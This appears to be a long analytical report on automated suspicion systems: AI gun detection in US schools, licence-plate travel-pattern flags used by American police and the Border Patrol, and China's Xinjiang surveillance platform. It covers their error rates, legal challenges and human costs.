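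The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

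Allen was waiting for a lift home from football practice with three friends. The four sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, their complaint alleges that officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot would not have updated when the alert's status changed, so anyone who received it would have had to check separately for changes.

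WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that after searching Allen, the officers gathered around the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They could have concluded this from the picture before leaving their cars.

### A suspicious object and a suspicious person

The software had classified an object. The inspector general found that the alert was triggered by the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the crisp packet, among other problems with the image, and both explanations could be right.

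No one can tell from the hand or the packet what the student intends to do. A stage prop or a security guard's pistol could set off the same alert. People inferred the rest, and by the time officers arrived, a possible gun had become a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen's friends also came under suspicion, even though the alert was about one student's hand. The Lawyers' Committee argues that officers should have separate grounds for suspecting each person they stop.

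According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. The skin-tone test of action recognition models showed that this reasoning is inadequate. A proper check would compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races, relative to how often they appear on camera. Bias could also affect how people respond to an alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, and testing the software could not answer that question.

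### Why human review fails

The district's review worked at Kenwood, where three people took about two minutes to see that there was no gun. The failure occurred because the principal did not know what they had decided.

Omnilert's monitors had already made a different mistake by forwarding the alert. They work under severe time pressure. According to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. A monitor who has to decide that quickly and fears ignoring a school shooting will sensibly forward doubtful cases. But the staff who receive a forwarded alert may take it as confirmation that somebody has seen a gun.

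People also tend to follow a machine's advice when better evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

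The students were not trained safety staff and no one's life was at risk, so the percentages would not carry over to a school. But the experiment shows that correct information on the screen is not enough if people have stopped looking at it. This also applies when the software misses a gun, because a guard who relies on it may watch the cameras less closely.

False alarms can have the opposite effect. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton published an experiment in which students worked on another task while alarms of varying reliability sounded. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If half the alarms were genuine, they answered about half, without being able to tell which were genuine. School staff can judge an alert more easily because it comes with a picture. But someone who has dismissed hundreds of alerts for umbrellas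 and phones will probably look less carefully at the next picture, as may have happened at Willesden Green.

Nobody has established how far either tendency influenced the people involved at Kenwood, but the breakdown in communication is much better documented. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, but the process did not require the officer or the precinct to check whether the alert was still active.

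The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The superintendent said much the same, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. If all of this is true, the fault lies in a design that let a cancelled alert reach armed officers as a report of a weapon.

### The gun that raised no alert

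On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student took out a pistol in the cafeteria at Antioch High School. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded Antonyous Henin and then shot himself. The next day a district spokesperson confirmed that the software had not detected the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

The district attributed the missed detection to the gunman's position and distance from the cameras. Omnilert says the gun was not visible to its software at all. In a statement published by WPLN News, the company said the district had connected the software to only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes the gunman kept the pistol hidden until the shooting.

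The same camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn, which Omnilert cites as evidence that the system was fully functional. These detections show that the camera was connected and that the software could recognise a gun in clear view, but they are little evidence of how well it would find a pistol held low in a crowd.

Whether Antioch counts as a false negative depends on which events the software was supposed to catch. A vendor might count only guns visible to a connected camera, and by that measure Omnilert missed nothing if its account is correct. Parents are more likely to count every gun drawn in a school that uses the software, and by that measure the system failed even if the model made no mistake. Both measures are reasonable, but only the second captures the protection that a school has bought.

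In May 2026, Henin sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

Better coverage might not have helped much. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that attackers usually hide their weapons until shortly before using them, which leaves almost no time to intervene. This fits Henin's recollection of being shot as soon as he looked at the gunman. The district's spokesperson replied that the software would have helped in attacks like the one at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker came from outside and walked the halls with a visible weapon. Marlow goes too far when he puts the chance of preventing a shooting at zero, because an alert about someone carrying a rifle across a car park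 could give staff time to lock the doors. But this case for the software covers only attacks in which the weapon is carried openly, and not those by students who bring a pistol in a rucksack.

### How often the alerts are right

Matthews reports the best figures, which come from the Maryland inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to Baltimore County's schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than four led to a police call.

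The data do not quite support the conclusion in the students' lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Some alerts concerned replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look, and an alert about a realistic toy gun may be useful even if it does not need a police response. The inspector general's figure therefore does not measure precision. Precision is probably higher than 1%, but nobody has published the breakdown needed to calculate it.

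The lawsuit also says the software gave the Kenwood detection a 90% probability of being a firearm. If such scores were reliable, about nine in ten detections that received them would be guns. That seems very unlikely in a school unless scores that high are rare, since so few of the forwarded alerts needed the police.

Recall is even harder to measure because real guns in schools are rare. A district could have officers carry unloaded guns past the cameras of an empty school, as TfL did at its closed station, and vary the distance, lighting and grip. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who co-directs a firearm injury institute at the University of Michigan, told Musa that no data show that gun-detection software prevents school shootings. Zimmerman still saw no reason for schools not to use it if they could afford it.

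A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another false alarm from Omnilert brought police to Parkville High School in Baltimore County, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

After the Antioch shooting, Nashville connected Omnilert to more cameras and put scanners from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Students walk between the scanners' sensors, which can find a weapon inside a bag or under a coat. The main weakness of cameras is that they cannot see hidden weapons, and the scanners address this only at the entrance.

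The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had already accused Evolv in November 2024 of making false claims, including that its scanners could detect all weapons and were more accurate and efficient than metal detectors. Evolv settled. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, or how they compare with metal detectors on false alarms, speed and labour costs. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

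An Evolv spokesperson pointed out that the FTC had not challenged "the core efficacy" of the company's products, Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. The order left Evolv free to sell its scanners, and the company says they have stopped students from bringing in guns. But a school that paid extra for a scanner because it was supposed to outperform a metal detector would care a great deal whether that was true.

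Parker and Pryce also report results from a 2024 trial of Evolv scanners in the New York subway. In about 3,000 searches, the scanners produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. The false-positive rate was about 4%, but roughly nine in ten alerts were false. At the same rate, a school with 1,000 students would search about 40 of them needlessly each morning. Laptops and metal pencil cases could raise that number. The results omit weapons that the scanners missed, so they cannot be used to estimate recall.

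### What the schools changed

Baltimore County retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025 and promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These include reviewing how many people receive alerts, holding training twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the original in-person training, because the district supplied no attendance records.

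Training is the weaker remedy, since the phone's display made it easy for the principal to miss the message. Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce the risk of a repeat, but in a real attack the principal needs to know immediately. More practically, the Lawyers' Committee suggests logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a report began with an AI alert. The students are asking the court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

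In neighbouring Baltimore, which had bought Evolv scanners for $5.5 million, councilman Mark Conway proposed public hearings on how schools buy and test these systems. The school board had approved the purchase without public input, in a single vote on nine items. Montgomery County, also in Maryland, signed a contract to try AI weapons screening two weeks after the Kenwood incident. It took about eight months to release the 33-page contract, and did so only after a public records request, according to Fox 5 DC's *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*.

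## American police: suspicion from licence-plate records

American police forces and the US Border Patrol now stop drivers because of where their cars have been, using records of the places and times at which cameras read their number plates. These records give police no picture of the suspicious behaviour to check, whereas the officers who handcuffed Taki Allen could look at the alert's picture and see that it probably showed a bag. Nobody appears to have published a measured hit rate for these stops, and courts have only begun to decide when police need a warrant to look at the records.

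### From a single plate to a travel history

Every plate-reader record of a car includes the car's plate number, so one query can collect all the records and put them in order.

These cameras are traditionally used to check each plate against a "hot list" of stolen cars and wanted people. This does not require a travel history, and police could delete any record that fails to match. A travel history exists only because the operator also keeps the records that do not match. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, runs more than 120,000 readers, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). Papers, Please! (2025), a campaign site on the right to travel, says Flock's database receives billions of records a month.

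Software can search such a database for patterns. It can count the states in which a plate has appeared, or find plates recorded near every one of several burglaries. To find cars travelling together, it can count how often two plates pass the same cameras within a minute or so of each other. These calculations are simple, and they all pick up innocent people too. For example, two neighbours who leave for the same factory at six every morning will appear to be travelling together.

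### What Flock has offered

Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) announced several tools for police:

- **Multi-State Insights** alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in more than one state. A Flock Safety press release gives the period as the past 30 days.
- **Plate Swap Insights** finds a plate that has appeared on different vehicles within 30 days.
- **Hotlist Hotspot Insights** maps where cameras most often record wanted vehicles.
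- **FreeForm** finds vehicles from a written description, such as a white pickup with a ladder in the back.

The same plate on two different cars is fairly good evidence that something is wrong, because it should almost never happen, but seeing one car in two states is not. Flock's announcement does not make clear what it means by "suspect vehicles". The software may follow cars across state lines only when police already suspect them, which would help an existing investigation, or it may pick the cars itself and so create the suspicion.

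FreeForm was open to early applicants from February 2025, and Flock planned to release the other three that March. Multi-State Insights may no longer be available. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, lists it among features "previously advertised", which could mean that Flock withdrew it, renamed it or just stopped promoting it. Greenwood also mentions tools that identify vehicles repeatedly seen together or at several locations.

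Some police already use a newer Flock system that answers open-ended questions about plate records, arrest records, case files and data bought from commercial brokers, according to files obtained by the magazine *Wired* in 2026. The ACLU's October report, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), gives this account. With such a tool, an officer could invent a new pattern and search for it the same afternoon, so a city council could no longer learn what the software can do from a list of named features.

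Flock says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025. Over 40% of the customers it surveyed said the technology had played a part in at least half of their stolen-vehicle recoveries. Both figures cover plate readers in general, and a hot list can find a stolen car without any pattern analysis.

### The ACLU report and Grace Knowles

Stanley's report opens with Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from Virginia who took a long road trip between jobs in September 2025. She says an officer pulled her over after she left New Orleans for Florida and told her she had stayed too long in the left lane. He asked where she had been and wanted proof. When she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed, told her he was with the FBI, and said a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns".

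By her account, he invited her into his car to see the software. It showed a map of the United States with circles where cameras had recorded her, and clicking on a circle brought up a photograph of her plate. He told her he had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system had no record of her there.

That last detail, if accurate, is the most worrying. Plate readers are at fixed points, so a missing record may mean only that the driver took a road without a reader, or that the software misread the plate. The officer treated a gap in the data as evidence of a lie, and Knowles needed a museum pamphlet to rebut it.

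Her account is detailed and plausible, but other cases have better evidence. Hers is one person's recollection, and it does not name the software or establish that the man worked for the FBI. TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over because license plate cameras say their travel* says the database probably belonged to Flock or a similar company, while Stanley suggests the stop could have been part of a Border Patrol programme.

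| Driver | What drew attention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, Texas, 2022 | An overnight trip towards the Mexican border and back | Testimony, police messages and a jury verdict |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, February 2025 | A Border Patrol request to stop his truck | Police and court records |
| A Wisconsin man, April 2025 | Repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal | A police note quoted by Stanley |
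| Grace Knowles, September 2025 | "Suspicious travel patterns" | Her own account |
| Melisa Kyle, Oklahoma, May 2026 | A California plate, then a deputy's search of Flock's records | A federal court ruling |

The table supports Stanley's main point, that police use travel records to find people to stop, not only to trace people they already suspect. It gives less support to the claim in the report's title that AI made the judgement. In Oklahoma the deputy chose the car and ran the search himself. In the other four cases, either an algorithm or a person looking through the records may have picked out the driver. The difference matters little to the driver, but anyone measuring error rates or writing a rule needs to know which it was.

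### The Border Patrol's programme

The best evidence that software selects drivers comes from an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. The Border Patrol's system collects plate records from its own cameras, and has drawn on those of the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. It uses these records to work out what the agency calls a vehicle's "pattern of life". An algorithm flags unusual routes for a person to inspect, and agents may then ask local police to stop the vehicle.

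Short trips to the border region, back roads and rental cars can all attract attention. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. One former official compared the system to the hunches agents used to form in the field, but with better technology.

Officers call stops based on these tips "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. The local officer finds a traffic offence and does not mention the tip. In Kingsville, Texas, the reason given for stopping Gutierrez Lugo was driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. He was carrying parcels from families in South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the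 money and the truck. The employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

The programme has also expanded beyond its first description in both place and time, a case of function creep. According to a 2017 policy document, agents would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended. When an AP photographer visited more than two dozen permitted sites in Arizona in October 2025, most of the hidden equipment was still there. One camera in the Phoenix area was over 120 miles from Mexico, beyond the 100-mile zone in which the agency usually works.

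Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that its use of plate readers is "governed by a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and by constitutional protections. It declined to describe operations, citing national security. For a time, the Border Patrol could search Flock's plate readers in 22 states. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with the agency "for now".

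### How often the flags are right

Tau and Burke report that a former agent in California said the pattern programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, searched the car, found nothing and remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the department's searches turn up nothing.

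None of these is a measurement. The 85% figure is from memory and describes an experienced agent working with the software, and Babb may have been speaking about roadside searches in general. The low base rate of smuggling makes 85% hard to believe for the software alone. Suppose one driver in 1,000 on a border route is smuggling and the software flags 80% of those who are. For 85% of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one innocent driver in 7,000. If it flagged one in 140, nine in ten of the flagged drivers would be innocent, much as Babb's remark implies. A rule as loose as "drove to the border and came back the next day" would surely flag more than one in 140 innocent drivers.

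A police force could easily calculate the precision of its stops, since officers generally record whether a search found anything. But it would have to know which stops began with a flag, and officers' reports often obscure this, which prevents anyone from checking whether the flags work. Babb testified that he used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden readers.

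### When looking at the records is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. If looking through plate records counts as a "search", police generally need a warrant. For decades it did not count as one, because anyone can see a car on a public road.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) complicated that answer. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of where a person's phone has been, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". In June 2026, the Court extended this to short periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones were near a credit union within half an hour before or after the crime. The Court rejected the government's argument that obtaining so little data could not be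 a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Neither decision was about cars. Google's service logged a phone about 720 times a day, to within 20 metres, indoors and outdoors, whereas a plate reader records a car only when it passes. But plate records share the feature that troubled the justices most in both cases: police can use them to reconstruct the past movements of anyone, including people nobody suspected at the time.

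*Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes a case in which Judge Sara Hill relied on that similarity on 1 October 2026. Deputy Freddie Alaniz saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he searched Flock's national database, and again after stopping her. He found 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month, questioned her about them and then searched the car, which contained methamphetamine (91 pounds, according to TechSpot). Hill ruled that the database search needed a warrant and threw out the drugs as evidence.

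Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, whereas Google's service would have logged over 20,000. Hill accepted that plate readers are less precise than phones but thought that cataloguing someone's whereabouts over an extended period still went too far. A federal judge in Norfolk, Virginia, had reached the opposite conclusion about that city's Flock cameras, because they record fixed points on public roads and do not follow drivers constantly. That case is on appeal. Flock said Hill's ruling went against "the overwhelming weight of authority", and most courts have indeed sided with the police. Her decision does not bind other judges. But the Norfolk reasoning depends on the gaps between cameras, so it weakens as cities and companies add more of them.

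If Hill's view prevails, automatic pattern detection would be harder to defend in court than ordinary look-ups. A deputy can ask for a warrant to see one car's history, but screening every driver for odd routes begins without a named suspect or evidence against anyone. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, also citing *Chatrie*, held that warrants for all the phones near a tower were unconstitutional for a similar reason. A court could still decide that no search takes place until a person looks at the result, and no ruling has settled that question.

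### Whether a flag can justify a stop

Even if police obtained the records lawfully, they need reasonable suspicion to stop the car. That means specific facts that would lead a sensible officer to suspect this particular person of a crime. This standard is lower than the probable cause needed for a warrant, and the Supreme Court has never expressed it as a percentage.

Often the flag does not have to meet the standard, because under *Whren v. United States* (1996) an officer who sees a real traffic offence may stop the driver whatever the true motive. Whisper stops rely on this rule. The police could not rely on it in Schott's case because the offence was not real. Babb claimed that Schott had drifted over a lane line, but dashcam footage contradicted this, according to Stanley. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for what the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury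 Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a statement by Schott's lawyers, calls an unconstitutional traffic stop scheme. According to Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026), the verdict centred on the missing offence and on evidence that the stop followed from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore does not establish that an overnight trip is too little to justify a stop, and a deputy who had waited for Schott to exceed the speed limit might well have won.

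The flag matters more once the car has stopped. *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) forbids officers from holding a driver for longer than the traffic matter requires, unless they have reasonable suspicion of something else. Deputies held Schott for more than an hour. If the driver has done nothing odd at the roadside, the travel pattern may be all the officer has to justify such a long detention.

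Courts have ruled on travel patterns before, though in those cases people rather than software had noticed them. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), a drug agent had stopped a man partly because he flew in early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale, a known source of cocaine, without checking any luggage. The Supreme Court found that this was not enough for reasonable suspicion because it described a great many innocent travellers. The Wisconsin man's trips to Michigan look very similar to the travel in *Reid*. But in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989) the Court accepted a combination of facts as reasonable suspicion, including a 20-hour round trip from Honolulu to spend 48 hours in Miami, tickets bought with a roll of $20 bills and a name that did not match the traveller's phone listing. It did not matter that these facts also matched a profile of drug couriers.

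A court that followed *Sokolow* would assess the facts behind the flag rather than the flag itself. If the records showed a car making six overnight trips to the border in a month and leaving the motorway before each checkpoint, an officer could describe those trips in court. A judge could weigh that evidence without knowing anything about the algorithm, because the software would only have found the facts, not added to them.

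The value of a score with no explanation depends entirely on how often such scores are right. The nearest precedent is probably *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court did not require records of the dog's performance in the field. It said that success in a proper training or certification programme could be enough to trust an alert, though the defence could challenge the training. Police could argue that they don't need to publish an algorithm's hit rate in the field either. But the dog had at least passed controlled tests in which somebody knew where the drugs were. Nobody has reported a comparable test of the Border Patrol's algorithm, so an unexplained flag from it should not be enough on its own.

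Police can fairly reply that an officer's hunches have no known error rate either, and that courts routinely defer to experience. But a lawyer can ask an officer in court what he saw and why it seemed odd. The Border Patrol's system also monitors millions of drivers, whereas an agent parked by a road can form hunches about only a few hundred cars in a shift. Even a small error rate in the system would therefore lead to many innocent people being stopped.

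### Local and state controls

Years ago, some American cities passed laws requiring public scrutiny before police buy surveillance technology. The laws were written with new equipment in mind, but most also address new uses of existing equipment in some way.

| City | Basic rule | New software on existing readers |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland (2018) | A privacy commission reviews the technology and the council must approve it, with a use policy and annual reports | Needs approval if it brings a purpose or manner of use that the council has not approved |
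| San Francisco (2019) | The Board of Supervisors must approve a use policy, with annual reports | A similar test, but since 2024 police may use new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy |
| New York City (2020) | Police must publish a policy and invite comments; the council has no vote | Police must publish an addendum for enhancements and new uses |

Oakland's rule is the strongest of the three for pattern detection. It would apply if police started using plate readers to look for suspicious routes, even if the cameras stayed the same. But someone in the police department has to recognise that a software update has introduced a new manner of use, and report it. Such a change is easy to miss when a supplier adds a feature to a package the city already pays for, as Flock did with its 2025 tools.

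Auditors have found patchy compliance. New York's police inspector general found in 2022 that the department had mostly met the letter of the disclosure law, but had grouped different technologies together and described them in generic terms. A new function could easily fit such a general description. In California, a 2015 state law requires every agency with plate readers to have a use policy. The state auditor examined four agencies in 2020 and found that the Los Angeles police had no such policy, and that none of the four had audited its users' searches. Of the 320 million images that Los Angeles had stored, 99.9% showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when they were recorded.

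One of those four agencies was the Marin County Sheriff. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the sheriff in 2021 for illegally sharing plate data with immigration authorities and other agencies outside California, and he agreed to stop in a 2022 settlement. Tau and Burke found that some counties had looked up plates for the Border Patrol's parent agency even in California and Illinois, which both ban sharing with federal immigration authorities. Banning access to a database has little effect if local officers can still run the searches and pass on the results.

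Limits on how long police keep records are harder to get around. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a hot list, which leaves no history to search. Virginia's 2025 law lets police keep records for 21 days, which would shorten any pattern they could find but still let them see a weekly trip three times.

Flock announced changes in August 2026, including a shorter standard retention period. According to Fortune (2026), police customers must also adopt an audit tool by 1 January that flags abnormal search behaviour and locks the user out until the department has reviewed it. The company will then be applying a form of behaviour detection to the police. The ACLU of South Dakota wants an independent evaluator to test the tool, and says officers have easily got around earlier rules requiring a reason for each search. Security Management,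 a trade magazine, notes that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them. The changes mainly target officers who look up former partners or run searches for immigration agents. An officer who follows up a travel-pattern alert is using the system as intended, so an audit for abnormal searches would probably not catch a bad stop based on that alert.

Fortune reports that dozens of cities and agencies have stopped working with Flock, mostly over immigration enforcement and officers' searches for personal reasons. El Cerrito, in California, voted 3–2 in May 2026 not to renew its contract, which will save it $315,000 over three years. The town will lose its own cameras, but its residents will still pass cameras in neighbouring towns, and police elsewhere may be able to search the records from those cameras.

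## Xinjiang: a police platform that flags lawful conduct

From about 2016, police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, used software that combined travel records with data on phones, electricity use and family ties to flag people. Much of the conduct it flagged was lawful, yet people who were flagged could spend months in a camp without seeing a lawyer or a judge. An American driver stopped because of a travel pattern can at least challenge the stop in court, as Alek Schott did.

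About half of Xinjiang's 26 million people are Uyghurs or members of other mostly Muslim groups. After riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks, the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. Two years later CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to predict terrorism by collating data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. Its product is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

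### What the platform collected

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Fuels Crackdown Minority Region* (2018) first described the platform, using notices that the police had posted for suppliers. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), an analysis of the phone app that officers used to communicate with it. The platform's data came from many places:

- cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision
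- "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers
- checkpoints, some with "data doors" that secretly read the identifiers of passing phones
- petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards
- electricity meters and parcel deliveries
- officials who visited homes and typed in details such as height, blood type and political affiliation

The platform linked these records to each person's national identity number, which police could use to put records from most of that person's life in order. American police can use a number plate in a similar way, but only to order the sightings of one car.

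### Lawful conduct as a warning sign

The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention. A few had some connection with violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Some covered people who had broken Chinese rules without violence, for example by going on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Others covered ordinary behaviour, such as seldom using the front door, giving up a smartphone, collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" or not taking part in activities organised by the local government. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks.

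When the platform found an irregularity, it sent a nearby officer an "investigative mission". The officer visited or questioned the person and picked an explanation from a menu.

| What triggered the mission | Some of the explanations on the menu |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, "no explanation" |
| Someone other than the owner fuelling a car | Borrowed, sold, rented or hired |
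| An identity card that had gone "off-grid" | Work elsewhere, school, hospital, left Xinjiang, detention |
| Staying abroad "for too long" | Study, business, tourism |

The officer then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. For people identified at checkpoints, the app's code contained three possible instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately.

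Many of these rules were simple. One told officers to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner, which would cover anyone who had borrowed a brother's car. People could also come under suspicion through their relationships, since the app told officers to look into those whose relatives had obtained a new phone number.

### What the app could and could not reveal

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to examine its code. Cure53 rebuilt many of the screens, and a person who knew the app recognised them. Human Rights Watch published the screens so that others could check its interpretation. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw the forms but no real cases, and could not rebuild some pages.

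The menus and categories built into this kind of code are good evidence of what the designers wanted officers to ask. The code cannot show how many people the platform flagged or how often each category led to detention, and it gives little evidence of how the central computers chose people. Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box" and could not tell how far it used anything more advanced than if-then rules.

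One menu suggests that the platform was less capable than its reputation. When it lost track of an identity card, the officer could select that the owner was in criminal detention or "political education", so the platform could apparently lose track of people the state was holding.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019) includes four leaked secret bulletins from the platform that connect its surveillance with the camps. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Translation of Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions* describes how the platform passed information between government units and categorised suspects, including students abroad.

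### The Aksu List

The app contains no record of what happened to the people it flagged, but a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, provides some of this information. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the spreadsheet, which lists over 2,000 people whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. The spreadsheet's title refers to them as the platform's "trainees", and each entry gives the reason for the detention, usually in a sentence or two.

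Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, had received the list from an anonymous source. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 people on it as close relatives. Human Rights Watch also rang a foreign number listed for one detainee, "Ms. T", and her sister answered. According to the list, the platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017. These checks make a forgery unlikely, although they cannot confirm every entry.

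Most people on the list had come under suspicion because of their relationships or communications, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone the authorities distrusted. Other recorded reasons included studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, using a file-sharing app, repeatedly switching off a phone and being young. Officials detained one man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. They detained another person after someone else used that person's lost identity card.

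Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these detainees had committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of them were on the list because a relative had downloaded or shared banned material, or had been detained for terrorism or extremism.

Most of the app's categories mention neither ethnicity nor religion, yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. About 80% of residents in that part of Aksu are Uyghur, so if detention had been unrelated to ethnicity, about 400 of the 2,000 people listed would have belonged to other groups. The list does not show whether the bias came from the rules, the data or the officials who made the final decision. It also omits people whom the platform flagged but officials did not detain, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a flag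 led to detention.

An official who worked with the platform described that final decision to Human Rights Watch in 2019. To meet local arrest quotas, officials had detained people "randomly", including drunks and people they considered lazy, accused them of extremism and put them in camps. So the software cannot account for all the detentions. Later, officials had so many flags to check that they cleared people without any real investigation. They asked leading questions, such as whether a villager had been working in the fields, and ticked the box when he agreed.

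In 2018 and 2019, officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty schemes, and to choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for work in distant factories. A procurement document from January 2020 records a contract worth nearly $43 million for a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which also has a large Muslim population.

### The Chinese government and the United Nations

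The Chinese government presents its measures in Xinjiang as lawful prevention. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, a 2019 white paper from the State Council Information Office, gives "top priority" to preventing terrorism and says other countries are looking for ways to do the same. The government described the camps as vocational training centres for people involved in minor offences and said the trainees were free to leave. It said they had all "graduated" by December 2019, and that Xinjiang had seen no terrorist attack since 2016.

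The UN human rights office reached a very different conclusion (OHCHR, 2022). It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, including 26 who had been detained or had worked in facilities there, and studied laws, official statements and leaked files. None of the former detainees interviewed had been free to leave. Officials began sending people to the centres in April 2017, about 18 months before regional law authorised this.

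OHCHR found that the official signs of extremism did not appear to rest on evidence linking them to terrorism or violence. One list of 75 signs included suddenly giving up drinking and smoking. Former detainees told the office that officials had sent them to a centre because they had downloaded WhatsApp, or to fill a quota. OHCHR concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

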